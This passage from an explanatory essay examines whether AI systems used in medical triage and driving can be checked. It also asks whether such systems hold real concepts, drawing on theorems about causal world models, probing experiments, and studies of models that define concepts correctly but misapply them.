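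A checker would also have only the patient's message to work with, and patients include only what they think is worth mentioning. If a patient did not mention a stiff neck, every step from the message to the advice could be valid and the advice could still be fatal. This problem does not arise in mathematics, where the statement contains everything that the proof has to establish.

Partial checks are still useful. A guard could search each conversation for danger signs and override any advice to stay at home. Suppose 20 of every 1,000 users have an emergency, and the guard catches 95% of those but also raises the alarm for 10% of everyone else. It would catch 19 emergencies and send 98 other people to hospital, so about one alarm in six would be genuine. Whether that is acceptable depends on how crowded the hospitals are and how many people learn to ignore the alarm. A second language model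 could do the checking instead, but it may miss the same emergencies if it learned from similar text.

A clinician who can examine the patient is a much better check, and a model can in turn check the clinician. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom et al., 2025), a collaboration with OpenAI, reports on this arrangement across 39,849 visits to 15 clinics in Nairobi. A tool built on GPT-4o reviewed clinicians' notes and warned them about possible mistakes, but the clinicians made every decision. Independent doctors judged that clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it. Patients' own reports of their recovery did not differ significantly between the groups. GPT-4o was also one of the three models in Bean's study, where only the person asking for advice could catch its mistakes.

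## Whether these systems lack concepts

When a proof checker can verify a language model's proofs, we don't need to know whether the model understands mathematics. Triage and driving have no such checker, so it matters more whether a system used for them has the relevant concepts and can apply them to a patient or a road unlike those in its training examples. Some theorems and experiments are evidence against the assumption, common among critics of statistical learning, that filtering data and correcting errors cannot produce concepts. Others support a weaker version of that assumption.

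### Competence without comprehension

The philosopher Daniel Dennett (2009), in *Darwin's "strange inversion of reasoning"*, recalled a critic who complained in 1868 that, on Darwin's theory, a perfect machine could come into being without anyone knowing how to make it. Dennett thought this description was accurate. Natural selection keeps the variants that work and discards the rest, and it has produced eyes and wings without understanding anything. He credited Alan Turing with a similar insight about computers, which can do arithmetic perfectly without knowing what arithmetic is. Dennett called this "competence without comprehension". A newly hatched cuckoo, for example, gets all the food by pushing its host's eggs out of the nest, but it has no idea why this works.

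Training resembles natural selection, since the computer keeps the parameter changes that lower the loss and nobody has to understand the result. This makes it plausible that a network could read X-rays well with no concept of disease. But natural selection also produced people, who do have concepts, so being produced by blind selection doesn't show that a system lacks them. Dennett held that comprehension comes in degrees and is built from simpler competences. He also advised against crediting a creature with comprehension if we can explain its abilities without it. By that rule, only abilities that would be hard to explain without concepts count as evidence of them.

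### A theorem about coping with change

*Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves that an agent that makes good decisions under a wide enough range of changes to its environment must have learned an approximate causal model of that environment. An agent here is anything that chooses between decisions, including a network that classifies images.

A causal model is a diagram with arrows from causes to their direct effects, together with the probability of each effect given its causes. Correlations contain less information. Records showing that roads are usually slippery when it rains are equally consistent with rain making roads slippery and with slippery roads causing rain. A causal model specifies which causes which, so someone can use it to calculate what will happen if they hose down a dry road.

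Regret measures how far an agent falls short of the best possible policy, a policy being a rule for choosing decisions:

regret = expected score of the best policy − expected score of the agent's policy

The proof reconstructs the causal model from the agent's decisions. In an invented example, a driving agent must choose a speed without seeing the weather or the road. Its score depends on the road and the speed it chooses.

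| | Dry road | Slippery road |
|---|---|---|
| Keep speed | 10 | 0 |
| Slow down | 6 | 6 |

If the road is slippery with probability p, the average score is 10(1 − p) for keeping speed and 6 for slowing down, so the best policy is to slow down whenever p is above 0.4.

An experimenter wants to find s, the probability that the road is slippery when it rains. She makes it rain, tells the agent, and sees it slow down. If the agent has no regret, s must be at least 0.4, but it could be anything from there to 1. To find it exactly, she mixes two changes. With probability q she makes it rain and lets the road respond, and otherwise she keeps the road dry. The agent knows q but not which of the two happened, so p = qs. She raises q from zero and notes where the agent switches from keeping its speed to slowing down. If it switches at q = 0.5, then

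s = 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8

She repeats this while preventing rain, and the alternative is now a road that she makes slippery herself. Suppose the probability of a slippery road without rain is 0.1. The two figures differ, so rain affects the road, and because the model allows no causal loops, the road cannot also affect the rain. She then leaves the weather alone and takes one more measurement to find the frequency of rain. She now has the complete causal model, and apart from the table of scores, she got all of it from the agent's decisions.

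If the agent has some regret, its switching point is less informative. The experimenter can conclude only that s is between 0.76 and 0.84 if the regret is up to 0.2, or between 0.4 and 1 if it is up to 2. Richens and Everitt proved that, in general, the error grows in proportion to the regret when the regret is small, and that weak causal links may go undetected. Conversely, they proved that an accurate causal model contains enough information to work out good decisions.

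### What the theorem assumes

The theorem holds for almost all environments, with exceptions only where the probabilities happen to cancel out exactly. Its other assumptions are more restrictive:

- The agent keeps its regret low under every change that sets or shifts a single variable, including variables it cannot see, and under every combination and random mixture of such changes.
- The agent knows which change has occurred. This makes the result stronger, because any knowledge needed to handle announced changes is also needed for unannounced ones.
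- The agent's decision does not affect the conditions that determine its score. Classifying an X-ray fits this assumption, but driving does not. Richens and Everitt expected the theorem to extend to such cases, and *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) cites later work that extends it.
- The best decision depends on how likely different conditions are. If slowing down were always best, an agent could do so forever without learning anything about rain.
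- The changes affect a fixed set of variables. The theorem does not cover the appearance of a new kind of variable, or a change in how cases are selected.

The theorem implies that a system without a good causal model will make poor decisions under some change in conditions, but it does not identify that change or show how likely it is. It also implies nothing about whether a system tested only in familiar conditions has such a model. For example, the model that rated pneumonia patients with asthma as low-risk was accurate only as long as nobody used it to change their treatment. Good results in familiar conditions are therefore weak evidence of a causal model, and the lack of one may do no harm while conditions stay the same.

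Even where the theorem applies, the agent has "learned" a model only in the sense that an observer could reconstruct it from the agent's decisions. The agent need not store the model in any recognisable form. Richens and Everitt nevertheless conclude that robust control requires a kind of understanding. Dennett's cuckoo is not a counterexample, because its routine works only in the sort of nest it evolved for.

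### World models in agents that take many steps

Richens, Abel and colleagues proved a related result in *General agents contain world models* (2025) for agents whose actions change what happens next. People use the term "world model" for many different things (*An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, 2026). In this theorem, it means an estimate of the probability that a given action in a given situation leads to a given next situation.

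The theorem concerns agents that can pursue goals made up of as many as n sub-goals in sequence. For each goal, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best achievable chance. To estimate P, a researcher offers the agent two incompatible goals, such as repeating an action many times and getting a certain result at most k times, or getting it more than k times. The agent's first move commits it to one of them, which indicates which is more likely to succeed. By varying k, the researcher can estimate P with an error of at most

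√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

With n = 51 and δ = 10%, the error for an outcome with an even chance is at most about 0.105. For an outcome with a probability of 0.001, the error is at most about 0.0067, which is more than six times the probability itself. Guaranteeing an estimate within 10% of that probability would require an agent that can handle goals with about 222,000 sub-goals. A very capable agent could therefore have a poor model of rare outcomes, including the dangerous ones. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that an agent need not learn low-probability outcomes.

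They also proved that an agent that pursues only immediate outcomes needs no world model, so the theorem gives no reason to expect one in a system that people judge one answer at a time.

Later papers relaxed some of the assumptions. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extended the result to agents that act partly at random and see only part of their environment. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) showed that good average performance is enough, whereas the original theorem required good performance on every goal.

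*World Models in Pieces* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) criticised that original requirement. It proved that an imperfect agent of a common type will always fail the requirement if the goals are long enough, plausibly because small errors compound. The paper proposes certifying an agent's world model one transition at a time. But its algorithm takes the true probability as an input, so it can only confirm an agent's model where that probability is already known.

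Nayebi describes two further limits. Even a perfect world model of this kind does not determine what would have happened in a particular case, such as whether a patient who died at home would have survived in hospital. And no theorem can guarantee that an agent distinguishes between two states if none of its goals depends on the difference. If nothing in a car's training depended on the difference between a bus that is loading children and a parked lorry, the theorems would not guarantee that the car represents it.

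### Board positions inside a network

Researchers can also look for concepts inside a network. The classic case involves Othello, a game played on an 8 × 8 board in which players turn over their opponent's discs by trapping a line of them. *Emergent World Representations* (2022) describes a small language model trained on lists of moves, without being told about the board or the rules. The model learned to predict legal moves with high accuracy, and it could not have done so by memorising games, because there are too many possible games.

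The researchers investigated with probes. A network turns its input into long lists of numbers called activations, and a probe is a small model that tries to predict something from them. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) reports that a very simple probe can recover the board:

score for "opponent's disc on this square" = w · h + b

Here h is the list of activations, and researchers fit the numbers w and b separately for each square.

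A probe can show that information is present but not that the network uses it. The researchers therefore changed the network's activations to represent a board with one disc flipped. They reported that the network's predictions changed to match the altered board, even when no game in its training data could have produced that board. This is good evidence of two of the three abilities on a very small scale. The network could recognize the same position when different sequences of moves led to it, and it could infer which moves were legal there.

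Researchers at Anthropic have done similar experiments on full-sized language models. In 2024 they found a pattern of activations in Claude 3 Sonnet that responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in photographs, although they had searched for such patterns using only text. In 2025 they had Claude 3.5 Haiku name the capital of the state containing Dallas. The activations included a pattern for Texas, and when the researchers replaced it with the pattern for California, the model answered Sacramento instead of Austin. The first experiment is evidence of recognition across very different forms, and the second is evidence of inference. However, the researchers said their method gave a satisfying account of only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Both models are now old, but newer and more capable ones are unlikely to have lost these abilities.

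### Good predictions from an impossible map

Other experiments found that networks could predict accurately without a coherent model of what they were predicting. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), researchers trained networks on directions for journeys through Manhattan, then reconstructed the street map implied by the networks' own directions. They added a non-existent street only when no real one could account for a direction, but the resulting map still contained streets with physically impossible orientations. After deliberately adding errors to directions from the true map for comparison, they concluded that occasional mistakes could not explain this result. Such a network may give good directions for ordinary journeys but fail when a closed road forces a detour.

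Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested whether a network trained on planetary orbits had learned Newton's mechanics. Kepler could predict orbits by fitting ellipses to them, but it took Newton's laws to explain the orbits and to solve other problems about motion. The network predicted the paths of planets accurately, even in simulated solar systems that were not in its training data. The researchers then trained it further on a small set of examples of the gravitational force on a planet, which follows the law

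F = GmM / r²

where m and M are the masses of the planet and its sun, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. A network that had already learned this law should have needed few examples. But the forces it predicted fitted a nonsensical law, and a different one for each sample of solar systems. The cyclone network FourCastNet had a similar gap, since it forecast storms fairly well while violating the balance of forces within them.

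Vafa and colleagues also developed a more general test, which they applied to Othello. They gave every board position a random label, yes or no, trained a network on a few labelled examples, and repeated this with many sets of labels. Two quantities show whether the network generalises by position:

R = chance of the same answer for two games that reach the same position

D = chance of different answers for two games that reach different positions

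Both R and D are necessary, because a network that always answered yes would score 1 on R and 0 on D. The Othello networks tended to give the same answer for positions with the same legal moves, even when the boards differed.

This later finding is compatible with the earlier Othello experiments, because a network can represent the board and use it to predict moves, yet depend on something else when it learns a new task. The later finding matters more than the earlier ones to anyone who hopes that a concept learned in one setting will carry over to another.

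These experiments used small networks trained on a single kind of data. They prove that a network can predict well without a coherent model, but not that current language models lack one. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) says it was unclear why the network failed on orbits despite training on as many as 20 billion tokens (small pieces of data). It argues that assumptions built into a network's design influence which world model it learns. If so, the failure may come from that design rather than from learning from examples as such.

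### Correct definitions and wrong applications

Someone who can define a haiku can usually recognise one. Exams rely on this, and they work because people misunderstand a concept in only a few typical ways, which well-chosen questions can rule out. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models that can define a concept can also use it. The study asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, and then to use the ones they had defined correctly.

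| Task | Result |
|---|---|
| Define the concept | 94% correct |
| Decide whether an example fits it | About 27% wrong (guessing would give 50%) |
| Produce an example that meets set conditions | 40% wrong |
| Edit an example so that it fits, or no longer fits | 40% wrong |

GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, failed to write a verse that followed it, and then correctly identified the words as not rhyming.

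The researchers also had models produce an example or a non-example of a concept, then judge in a separate conversation whether it was an example. On a scale where 0 is perfect agreement and 1 is no better than guessing, GPT-4o scored 0.64 and o3-mini, a newer OpenAI model, scored 0.03. A model that learns from text therefore need not contradict itself in this way. But in another test, where models graded answers to questions they had written, o3-mini was wrong about a third of the time.

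Mancoridis and colleagues say that no person who understood these concepts would make such mistakes, but they give examples rather than measuring how people do on the same tasks. Students often learn a definition and then misapply it. Some of the test cases were also debatable, such as online posts in which experts had looked for psychological biases. The models tested date from 2024 and early 2025, so the study cannot show how often current models fail. It does show that a correct definition can be poor evidence of how well a model will apply a concept.

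Science News' *Why large language models aren't headed toward humanlike understanding* describes an earlier test by the computer scientists Melanie Mitchell and Martha Lewis. If abcd becomes abce, people can work out what ijkl becomes, and they can solve the same kind of puzzle in an alphabet with its letters rearranged. The GPT models tested, which are also old now, could solve the first puzzle but usually failed at the second.

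### Whether understanding would secure reliability

Mitchell says that "being reliable and doing the right thing in a new situation" is the core of understanding. On that definition, understanding ensures reliability only because reliability is part of what the word means. People would have to see a system succeed in new situations before they could say that it understood, so they couldn't use its understanding as a reason to rely on it there.

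If understanding means having the three abilities, it makes some failures less likely but does not prevent all failures. The remote worker who wrongly told a Waymo car that a school bus had no active signals presumably knew what a school bus was. Richens and colleagues note that an agent could have a good world model and still fail because it plans badly.

An invented comparison shows when the concept is worth having. Suppose a machine without it makes an error in 1 in 1,000 familiar cases and in half of unfamiliar ones. A person who has the concept makes an error in 1 in 100 familiar cases and 1 in 50 unfamiliar ones. If u is the share of cases that are unfamiliar, their error rates are equal when

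0.001(1 − u) + 0.5u = 0.01(1 − u) + 0.02u

This gives u = 0.018, so the machine makes fewer errors if fewer than about one case in 54 is unfamiliar. Nobody knows beforehand what the machine's error rate will be in unfamiliar cases, or exactly how common those cases will be. This uncertainty is the best practical reason to want a system that has the concept.

*Beyond World Models* (2025) argues that even a system with a world model could lack human-like understanding. That may be true, but it affects safety only if whatever is missing leads to errors.

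### The evidence for each ability

The evidence is strongest for recognising a thing in unfamiliar forms. Language models have internal patterns that respond to the same thing in different languages and in pictures, and the cyclone network could forecast strong storms in an ocean for which its training data contained none. But success in one domain does not guarantee success in another. Several of the vision-language models tested on chest X-rays in 2026 could not reliably tell whether a finding was present.

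The most impressive evidence that these systems can infer what follows comes from mathematics. Claude and a mathematician produced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that contains inferences nobody had made before. The proof is good evidence that a model can make such inferences, but it doesn't show how often the model gets them right, because Lean rejects the failed attempts. The evidence from driving is much weaker, since Waymo's software detected dangerous floodwater and still drove into it.

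The evidence is weakest that these systems can tell when a concept does not apply. In 2026, leading models confidently described medical images that nobody had attached. The cyclone network did not flag that a storm was outside the range of its training data. The older models that could define concepts often failed to judge whether an example fit them, which is a direct test of this ability. None of this proves that the best current systems lack the ability, but it would be unwise to assume that they have it.

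### Whether anyone could certify a concept

To certify one of these abilities, engineers would need a guarantee that covers untested forms and situations. The theorems could in principle provide one, but only for an agent that had already shown low regret across a very wide range of changes or goals.

The less an agent has been tested, the harder it is to predict. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) derives limits on how well anyone can predict an agent's behaviour in new conditions from its past behaviour, even assuming that a world model guides it. For example, records of earlier drives in the rain could not distinguish between two agents that always slowed down, even if one put the chance of a slippery road at 0.5 and the other at 0.9. If the council then spread grit that halved this chance, the first agent's estimate would fall to 0.25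 and it would not slow down, while the second's would fall to 0.45 and it still would.

Researchers can sometimes find a concept in a network and show that it affects the output, but they cannot yet show that it will be active every time it should be. Agents built from language models are even harder to inspect. According to *Agentic Cognitive Depth* (2026), current agents often have parts of a world model, but these are usually scattered across prompts, parameters, databases, tools and controlling software. Formal verification would require an exact specification of the concept, which nobody can write for concepts such as "pedestrian" or "emergency".

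Developers can still measure one ability over a range of cases they define in advance. For example, they can test whether a system recognises stop signs partly hidden by snow, stickers or scaffolding. But a system with no concept of a stop sign could pass the same test, and the developers would need new photographs before making any claim about signs partly hidden by ivy.
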